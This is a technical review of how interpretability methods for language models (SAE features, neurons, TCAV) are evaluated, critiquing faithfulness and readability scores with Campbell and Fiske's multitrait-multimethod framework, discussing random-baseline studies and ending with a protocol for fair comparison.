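Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, point out that every score reflects both the trait it is meant to measure and the method used to measure it. In a study of schoolchildren that they discuss, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but their ratings of courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The high correlation may therefore reflect classmates giving high ratings for everything to the children they liked, rather than a link between courtesy and honesty.

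Someone who measures several traits with only one method could not discover this problem, and neither could someone who measures one trait with several methods. Campbell and Fiske therefore recommend measuring at least two traits with at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table. They give four rules for reading it:

1. Measures of the same trait by different methods should have a correlation clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing.
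2. That correlation should be higher than the correlations between measures that differ in both trait and method.
3. It should also be higher than the correlations between different traits measured by the same method.
4. The pattern of correlations between traits should be the same for every combination of methods. If courtesy is closer to honesty than to poise in one part of the table, it should be closer in the other parts too.

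The first rule tests convergent validity, and the others test divergent validity. Of the four traits that Campbell and Fiske show from the study of schoolchildren, only "school drive" passed the second rule.

Li and colleagues' results contain a small table of this kind. The traits are input and output readability, and the methods are EmbDist and EmbCos. The numbers in brackets are subset consistencies, and the rest are Kendall's τ.

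| | IN-EmbDist | IN-EmbCos | OUT-EmbDist | OUT-EmbCos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IN-EmbDist | (0.98) | | | |
| IN-EmbCos | 0.50 | (0.97) | | |
| OUT-EmbDist | 0.10 | 0.14 | (1.00) | |
| OUT-EmbCos | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.38 | (1.00) |

The correlations for the same trait are 0.50 and 0.38. Both are higher than every correlation between input and output readability, whether the methods differ (0.08 and 0.14) or match (0.10 and 0.06). The table therefore meets the first three rules. The fourth rule needs at least three traits because two traits have only one correlation between them, which leaves no pattern to compare.

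The low correlations are good evidence that input and output readability are separate properties. Noise cannot explain them, since all four scores are reliable, and a difference in method cannot explain them either, since IN-EmbCos and OUT-EmbCos use the same formula. A concept with coherent input tokens may promote incoherent output tokens, so it is better to report input and output scores separately than to average them.

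The evidence for convergence is weaker. Campbell and Fiske describe a scale from reliability, shown by agreement between very similar methods, to validity, shown by agreement between very different ones. EmbDist and EmbCos use the same tokens and embeddings, so their agreement is closer to the reliability end, and 0.50 is rather low for methods with so much in common. Such agreement is also not enough to establish validity, since IN-EmbDist correlates moderately with IN-EmbCos but does badly against the human ratings.

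Human ratings can serve as a third method, which differs much more from the other two. EmbCos passes again, because its correlations with ratings of the same side (0.56 and 0.67) are much higher than with ratings of the opposite side (0.18 and 0.17). Neither validity table includes the correlation between the raters' own input and output scores, which would be useful. If it were high, the raters, like the children's classmates, might have let their impression of one side influence their judgement of the other.

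### Faithfulness scores agree mostly when they share a method

Li and colleagues report that their six remaining faithfulness measures have a moderate correlation with one another, about 0.5 on average. The average hides large differences between the 15 pairs:

| What the two measures have in common | Number of pairs | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| The perturbation, and a logit as the output measure | 2 | 0.89–0.90 |
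| A logit as the output measure, but not the perturbation | 4 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Ablation, but not the kind of output measure | 5 | 0.35–0.59 |
| Neither | 4 | 0.13–0.17 |

The pairs that agree most are TClass and PClass under the same perturbation. These scores are identical whenever the model's top prediction is correct, so their agreement is no evidence that either one measures faithfulness. The pairs that agree least combine ABL-Loss or ABL-Div with one of the GRAD scores. These pairs are the best test of convergent validity because their definitions have the least in common, and they hardly agree at all. Noise does not explain the disagreement, since the scores have subset consistencies of 0.93 to 0.97.

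The correlations between faithfulness and readability measures range from 0.00 to 0.30. Li and colleagues interpret these low values as a sign that the two properties are distinct. But ABL-Div and ABL-Loss break Campbell and Fiske's second rule. ABL-Div correlates more strongly with IN-EmbCos (0.30) than with GRAD-TClass (0.17), and ABL-Loss correlates more strongly with IN-EmbCos (0.27) than with either GRAD score (0.13 and 0.15).

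A Kendall's τ of 0.30 is stronger than it looks, since it corresponds to a Pearson correlation of about 0.45 for normally distributed scores. Pooling SAE features with neurons may account for some of this correlation, because SAE features did better on both measures.

Even if all the correlations between faithfulness and readability had been close to zero, they would not have shown that the properties are distinct. Faithfulness scores come from perturbing h and readability scores from comparing embeddings, so the difference in method alone could keep the correlations low. Even ABL-Div and GRAD-TClass, which are supposed to measure the same property, have a correlation of only 0.17.

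A proper test would need at least two methods that each measure both properties. One method could use the tokens a concept promotes, scoring readability by how coherent they are and faithfulness by how much their logits change when the concept is ablated. Another could use a language model as a rater. To score readability, the rater would read several passages and try to pick out the one that doesn't belong. To score faithfulness, it would read pairs of texts that the model wrote with and without the concept, and try to tell which was which. If the two scores for each property agreed better with each other than with either score for the other property, that would be evidence that the properties are separate.

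The weak agreement between faithfulness measures could have several causes. GRAD adds a little of a concept and ABL removes it, so they may measure different properties that are both called faithfulness. Technical choices could also contribute. If the GRAD scores follow the formula in Li and colleagues' main text, they depend on the length of v, which does not affect ablation. The signs of the scores also matter. GRAD-TClass and ABL-TClass should correlate negatively, because they have opposite signs for a concept that supports the right answer. Their correlation is 0.60, so Li and colleagues probably took absolute values or flipped one of the signs. Until the cause of the weak agreement is known, papers should name the score they used, such as ABL-Div, and avoid general claims about "faithfulness".

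Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026) object in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* that the original rules compare raw correlations, which include measurement error, and have no significance tests. They recommend measuring every combination of trait and method several times, using a statistical model to estimate the correlations without the error, and testing each rule formally. For scores that depend on a sample of text, the ten batches could serve as the repeated measurements. However, Marsh and colleagues demonstrate their approach on data from 18,047 students, and 200 concepts may be too few to fit such a large statistical model. A simpler option is to resample the concepts many times, recompute the table each time, and count how often each rule holds.

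### What could replace human ratings for faithfulness

Li and colleagues could test concurrent validity only for readability, because people can judge whether they understand a list of tokens but can't see whether the model uses the concept. If raters scored faithfulness, they would probably reward explanations that sound plausible, and their scores would measure something closer to readability.

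A faithfulness score is best tested on a model in which researchers planted the concept themselves and so know the right answer. Kumar and Ahuja used this idea for their three explanations with a known order of faithfulness. For a concept in the middle of a language model, a researcher could add a small component that reads a direction v and raises the logit of one token by a chosen amount. If the researcher plants ten such directions with different strengths, a valid score should rank them by strength. The researcher should also include decoys, which are directions that are active on the same texts but that no later layer reads. A score that does not separate the decoys from the real concepts is measuring correlation.

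A more natural version would train two copies of a model, freezing every layer up to the one where the concept is and training only the later layers. One copy learns to respond in a particular way whenever the concept is active, and the other learns the same response to an unrelated signal. Because the early layers are frozen, h is the same in both copies for the same text, and so are the concept's activations and top input tokens. IN-EmbCos therefore cannot change, but a valid faithfulness score should be much higher in the copy that learned to use the concept. This tests both kinds of score on the same concept and text.

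A concept planted by adding a component by hand is simpler than anything a model learns in ordinary training, with no backup in later layers and no overlap with other concepts. A trained copy is more realistic, but it may detect the concept through a different direction from the one the researcher intended. A score must therefore pass on planted concepts to be worth using, but it still needs the controls for edit size, replacement values and compensation on a real model.

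Another possible standard is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do, which Poché and colleagues measure with a simulated user. This standard is closer to the reason people want explanations, but the result depends on both readability and faithfulness.

### Whether readable features are also useful

If readable concepts were usually the ones that affect the output, a readability score could also be an easy way to find those concepts. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of this idea on 90 SAEs for three language models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The SAEs covered five architectures and six levels of sparsity, from about 50 to 820 active features per token.

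The interpretability score was a language-model rater's accuracy at detection, the yes-or-no test described earlier. To measure usefulness, Wang and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE and used them for steering, which means adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to h while the model writes. Another language model gave the resulting text three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero.

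SAEs with higher interpretability scores tended to steer better, but the link was weak. Kendall's τ was 0.30, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. It also varied with the design:

| SAEs compared | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|
| All 90 | 0.30 |
| Gated architecture | −0.20 |
| The four other architectures, each separately | 0.32 to 0.42 |
| About 50 active features per token | 0.54 |
| About 820 active features per token | −0.05 |

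The rows for separate architectures and sparsity levels cover only 15 to 18 SAEs each, so most of the differences between them could be due to chance. For example, the negative value for the Gated architecture is well within the range Wang and colleagues would expect if there were no relationship.

The study's design makes it hard to generalise from the 0.30 correlation. The study compares average scores for whole SAEs, and these can correlate differently from the scores of individual features inside one SAE. A language model produced both scores, which could raise the correlation, while noise in the scores would lower it. The average steering scores were also very low, between 0.13 and 0.17 out of 2, which made it hard to tell SAEs apart. Finally, steering tests what happens when someone adds a large amount of a concept, not whether the model normally uses it.

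Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most affected the model's confidence in its top next tokens. This more than doubled the average steering score in all three models. The correlation between an SAE's interpretability and its gain in steering score was −0.07, not clearly different from zero, and they conclude that interpretability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer best.

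The paper measured each SAE's percentage improvement over its own original score, which does not support that conclusion. Suppose selecting features raises one SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after the selection, but its score improves by 100% while the other's improves by 200%. Correlating interpretability with the final steering score would have tested the conclusion directly. The result does show that interpretability does not predict how much an SAE will gain from selecting its features.

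### Why data about activations cannot settle the matter

Guo and colleagues give a more fundamental reason not to infer effects from activations. Suppose two coordinates of h are equal on every text in a sample, and the model's output equals the second coordinate. The first coordinate then correlates perfectly with the output, although changing it alone would not affect the output. If the output equalled the first coordinate instead, the sample would contain the same activations and outputs, so no statistic computed from them can distinguish the two models.

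Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this for any intervention whose average edit lies at least partly outside the space of differences between the observed activations. That condition is easy to meet with a small sample. Their groups of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so the activations in a group could differ along at most ten dimensions, while h has hundreds or thousands. Nearly all of a typical steering edit was outside that space. With a very large and varied sample, the proof may no longer apply, but a correlation can still be misleading because features tend to occur together.

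Guo and colleagues found large errors in practice on four models. They selected SAE features with a statistical method that ranks features by how well their activations predict the answer. They then compared the slope of a linear probe, fitted to the activations and outputs, with the output's actual slope along each feature's direction. The actual slope was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's. The probe also predicted the right sign for only 17% to 35% of the ablations that had an effect, far fewer than the gradient did. Reversing the probe's predictions would not improve its score, because a prediction of zero counts as wrong, and the probe predicts zero for features that are never active on the final token.

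The choice of score also affected which features looked important. Guo and colleagues chose up to ten features per task with several methods and ablated each set on new prompts. For every model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had a larger average effect than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Guo and colleagues planned this comparison before running it, but after seeing their main results.

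Guo and colleagues did not test readability scores, but their argument also applies to IN-EmbCos. A concept's top input tokens depend only on the layers up to the concept, so IN-EmbCos would be the same however the later layers used the concept. Any link between IN-EmbCos and a concept's effect therefore depends on how models happen to learn, and researchers have to measure it for each kind of model. In Pythia-70M, IN-EmbCos correlates with ABL-Div at τ = 0.30.

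On the output side, the list of promoted tokens does depend on the later layers or the unembedding matrix, so one would expect OUT-EmbCos to be a better guide to a concept's effect. Liu and Deng found that features with coherent promoted tokens changed the output more, but in Li and colleagues' results, OUT-EmbCos has a correlation of only 0.11 with ABL-Div. Liu and Deng used larger models, compared features that passed all their tests with features that failed, and did not match the strength of activation. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. A simple test would be to compute OUT-EmbCos and a size-matched ablation score for the same random sample of features.

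## Using the scores to compare explanation methods

Li and colleagues used their scores to compare neurons, SAE features and TCAV in the third layer of Pythia-70M. For neurons and SAE features, they averaged each score over 100 randomly chosen concepts. For TCAV, they trained a single concept to detect harmful questions. SAE features beat neurons on every measure in the comparison, and the TCAV concept beat both.

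Human ratings separated the methods less than the automatic scores did. Li and colleagues point out that their raters mostly gave scores from 2 to 4 and rarely used 1 or 5, but a narrow range shrinks the spread within each method as well as the gap between methods. Gaps on different scales are comparable only after each is divided by the standard deviation within methods. Suppose SAE features average 0.30 on EmbCos and neurons 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.20, while their human ratings average 3.2 and 2.9, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Both gaps are half a standard deviation, even though the gap in ratings looks small on a five-point scale.

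### One chosen concept against a hundred random ones

The TCAV result has the weakest support in the comparison because it comes from a single concept. A randomly chosen SAE feature would beat the SAE average about half the time, so one TCAV concept scoring above that average doesn't show that TCAV usually beats SAEs. The concept scored higher on several measures, but some of them are closely correlated, so together they provide less evidence than independent measures would.

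The TCAV concept was also not chosen at random. It represents harmful requests, which have an obvious vocabulary, and its classifier learned from examples that other researchers had already collected on that theme. The concept's top input tokens include "fraudulent", "violence" and "stealing", and it promotes tokens such as "illegal" and "unlawful". A TCAV concept for sarcasm might have much less coherent tokens.

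SAE features vary a great deal in coherence. In the sample of Li and colleagues, the compass feature is in the top tenth, while the word list for a feature in the bottom tenth includes "carbohydrates", "musician" and "caution". Reporting the share of SAE features that the TCAV concept beats would be more informative. If it beats 80% of them, an SAE with thousands of features still has hundreds that score higher.

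The comparison between SAE features and neurons is fairer, since both samples are random and the same size. Its faithfulness scores still lack matched-size controls, and Pythia-70M is far smaller than the models people most want to explain. The comparison also includes no random directions, so even if SAE features score better than neurons, we can't tell how much the SAE has learned.

### SAEs with random parts

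Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines. Each is an SAE that trains normally except for one part:

- In the Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions stay at their random starting values, and only the rest of the SAE learns.
- In the Soft-Frozen Decoder, the decoder directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
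- In the Frozen Encoder, the encoder directions stay random, and the SAE learns only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

The idea for the Soft-Frozen Decoder came from watching an ordinary SAE train. After 5% of training, the SAE already explained 80% of the variance in h, compared with 86% at the end, although most of its decoder directions had barely moved.

The main tests used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on 500 million tokens. To measure interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 features, then used the description to separate 50 texts that activate the feature from 50 random texts that don't. Sparse probing finds the single feature that best separates texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and measures how accurately that feature classifies them. Causal editing transfers feature values between two inputs, for example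 to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The causal editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and success at leaving others alone.

The headline results are close. The baselines reached 0.87 on interpretability, 0.69 on probing and 0.73 on editing, compared with 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for the fully trained SAE. But these figures take the best baseline for each measure. The full results for one SAE design, BatchTopK, with about 160 active features per token, are less uniform:

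| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Guessing scores about 0.5 on probing. An edit that does nothing should also score about 0.5 on editing, because it leaves the other facts alone but fails to change the chosen one. The Frozen Decoder keeps 87% of the trained SAE's advantage over these baselines on probing, but only 25% on editing. In layer 19, the trained SAE scores just 0.51 on editing, so the test cannot distinguish it even from an edit that does nothing.

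It is also too strong to say that the baselines "match" the trained SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues ran 30 significance tests per measure, across three layers, two SAE designs and all the baselines. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 tests for variance explained, 21 for probing and 20 for editing. Each test used only three training runs per SAE, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that the two perform equally. For the probing scores of 0.72 and 0.69, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.02 to 0.08.

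### How random the baselines are

The Soft-Frozen Decoder's directions are only partly random. A unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction equals 0.8 times that direction plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction, which training can change freely. The vector can therefore reach a cosine of about 0.6 with almost any target, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

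Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability of an arbitrary feature direction lying within reach of any decoder vector is below 10⁻³¹⁵. This rules out an exact match, but not a cosine of 0.6, which may be enough for a useful feature. Their results suggest that letting the decoder vectors move slightly helps. With fixed directions drawn uniformly at random, the SAE explained 43% of the variance and scored 0.56 on editing. When the vectors could move but had to keep a cosine of at least 0.95 with their starting directions, it explained 69% and scored 0.68, although probing did not improve.

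The Frozen Decoder in the table also reflects some information about the model. Its directions come from a distribution with the same covariance as real hidden representations, so they tend to align with the directions along which h varies most.

For readability, the encoder matters more than the decoder. The activation function a(h) contains only the encoder direction, and both decoder baselines have trained encoders, so their interpretability scores do not show how readable random concepts are. The Frozen Encoder's concepts are random directions with learned thresholds, and only about 30% of its features scored above 0.7. The trained SAE averaged 0.90. The interpretability score seems to detect learning in the encoder, though this result comes from a single run.

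Sparse probing is harder to defend. Korznikov and colleagues note that when an SAE has tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. A high probing score may therefore mainly reflect the size of the SAE.

### A test with known features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. These features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each data point was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. They trained four SAE designs, each with 3,200 features and about 20 active at a time to match the data. They counted a true feature as recovered if some decoder direction had a high cosine similarity with it.

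When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, recovered three out of 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps the same number of features on every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%.

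Good reconstruction is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found the right features. But the low recovery rates exaggerate the practical problem, because the SAEs found mostly the common features. In the test data, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of activations, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. The rarest features appear about once in 300,000 data points.

The artificial data may also have more active features per dimension than a language model does. It has one for every five dimensions, while the Gemma SAEs in the table have one for every 14. TopK's success did not carry over to Gemma, where its random baselines came about as close to its trained version as the other designs' baselines did to theirs.

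### SAEs trained on untrained models

Another control randomises the language model and trains the SAE as usual. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. In one version, they replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In another, they kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. In a third, they used the models' weights from before training.

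For Pythia-6.9B, the fuzzing scores of SAEs on the random and trained models overlapped. In another control, each token got a new random embedding every time it appeared, and scores fell to near chance. The random model probably scored higher than this control because it still gives the same word a similar vector each time. An SAE can find that vector, and a rater can easily describe a feature that fires on one word.

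Heap and colleagues confirmed that the features themselves differed between the trained and random models. For each feature, they computed the entropy of its activation over tokens, which is low if the feature fires on only a few. In the trained model, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract patterns. In the random models, it was lower and did not rise in the same way. Entropy is useful only alongside a readability score, because even the features from the constantly changing embeddings had high entropy.

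The gap between trained and random models was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M. Readability scores may therefore be better at distinguishing trained from random models for the model that Li and colleagues used than for larger ones. The fair control for EmbCos is the random model that keeps the trained embeddings. With random embeddings, "north" and "south" would have a cosine similarity near zero, so EmbCos would be low even for a feature that fires only on compass directions.

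### Weak scores, weak SAEs or real structure

Both papers attribute the problem mainly to the scores. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs in general. The objection is strongest for sparse probing and for description-based scores that use random inactive texts.

The artificial data suggests that the SAEs are also part of the problem. One design recovers only three of 3,200 features even when its size and sparsity are exactly right, and choosing a different score would not fix that. It is uncertain how far this applies to language models, because nobody knows their true features.

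Some of the high scores are probably deserved, because the decoder baselines have trained encoders and a random network does respond to individual words. A feature for the word "north" in such a network is readable and may accurately describe the network's activations, but it isn't evidence of anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues suggest that the text already has a sparse structure that random networks preserve or even amplify, though they leave the question open.

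The replies to Heap and colleagues have been informal. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, several interpretability researchers, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, think the results are valid but partly due to the automatic interpretation method. This account is second-hand, and it agrees with the paper's own conclusion more than it contradicts it. Nobody seems to have published a detailed reply to Korznikov and colleagues.

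Lamsiyah and colleagues treat the two kinds of control as complementary. An SAE can pass either test and fail the other, because a random SAE on a trained model tests whether training the SAE improved the score, while a trained SAE on a random model tests whether the score depends on anything the language model learned.

### What an average over concepts hides

Even when a method clearly beats random baselines on average, the result can be misleading. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, argue that researchers should judge the whole set of features as a vocabulary for explaining the model. Ideally, each feature would be an "atomic interpretable unit", standing for exactly one concept that no other feature represents. The set should also cover all the relevant concepts, contain no features that never fire, and use only a few features on each input.

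A plain average gives every feature the same weight, although the model uses some far more than others. Zhang and Wang measure a feature's dominance on an input as its activation divided by the total activation of all features. Across more than 600 SAEs, the ten features that fire most often account for a median of 7.8% of the activation on an input. In an SAE with 4,000 features, ten features with average activation would account for 0.25%.

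To test for mixed meanings, Zhang and Wang give a language model a feature's description and three texts with low, medium and high activation. The model has to rank the texts by activation, and random guessing would succeed one time in six. It ranks all three correctly 61.8% of the time for the most dominant quarter of features, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The dominant features do worse in 65% of SAEs.

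The overall gap is small, but it can change which method looks better:

| SAE design | Average of all four quarters | Most dominant quarter |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 63.1% | 59.2% |
| Gated | 59.5% | 60.8% |

TopK scores best on the plain average, while Gated scores best on the features with the most activation. The comparison is only illustrative, because the Gated SAEs may have had many more active features per input.

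Redundancy is a separate problem because an SAE can raise its average score by repeating its best features. Suppose an SAE has five features that score 0.8 and five that score 0.2, for an average of 0.5. If it splits each good feature into three near-copies, the average rises to 0.65, although the SAE represents nothing new. Zhang and Wang count two features as redundant if their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times as many redundant connections per feature as the average active feature (95% confidence interval 1.51 to 1.74).

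Near-copies can be hard to spot because they may fire in different places. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature fires on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample, but only seven times together. The cosine between their encoder directions is 0.21, while the cosine between their decoder directions is 0.74. When Zhang and Wang added each decoder direction to the same set of prompts, both raised the logit of the token "aim", by an average of 0.56 and 0.61. These features would count as two separate concepts under a readability score based on input tokens, although they add similar vectors to the model's activations.

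A feature with a large share of activation may not matter to the output. Zhang and Wang describe dominant features as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but an ablation score would test that more directly than activation share does. To measure how well an SAE explains the model's output, researchers could weight each feature's readability by its ablation score instead of its activation share.

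### A protocol for a fair comparison

1. Use the same model, layer, type of activation and evaluation text for every method. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a benchmark for controlling a model's output language in which a simple difference between average activations scored 84.5 and SAE features scored 42.3. The first method used layer 20 and the second layer 25, so the scores do not show how much of the gap is due to the SAE.
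2. Match how the concepts are chosen. One option is to compare random neurons and SAE features with 100 TCAV concepts from a list written in advance. Another is to start with named concepts, pick the best neuron and SAE feature for each on one set of texts, and score all the methods on another set. The first option compares typical concepts, and the second compares how well each method finds a concept that someone already has in mind.
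3. When comparing SAE designs, match the number of features, the average number active per token and the training data. Exclude features that never fire by the same rule for every design, and report how many there were.
4. Add random controls and score them in the same way. For readability, the most important one is the Frozen Encoder. For effects along the decoder direction, use the Frozen Decoder. Neurons need random directions with thresholds that make them fire equally often, and TCAV needs classifiers trained on random groups of texts. An untrained copy of the language model tests whether a readability score reflects anything that model learned.
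5. Report the gap between each method and its control for every measure separately, along with the score for guessing or doing nothing. A single pass or fail would hide differences like those between probing and editing.
6. Show the full distribution of scores. Useful summaries include the quartiles, the share of concepts that beat 95% of the random controls, and the probability that a random concept from one method beats a random concept from the other.
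7. For SAEs, report scores separately for the most dominant quarter of features. Group features with nearly identical decoder directions, and show how the average changes when each group counts once.
8. Give a confidence interval for every difference. With 100 concepts per method and equal spread, the 95% interval extends about 0.28 standard deviations on either side of the difference. With 400 per method, it extends 0.14. If the claim is about an SAE design, repeat the training with more than three random seeds.
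9. Keep the passages, explainer and rater the same for scores from a language model, since these choices can matter more than the SAE design. Then repeat the whole comparison on a second layer and a larger model before claiming that one method is better in general.
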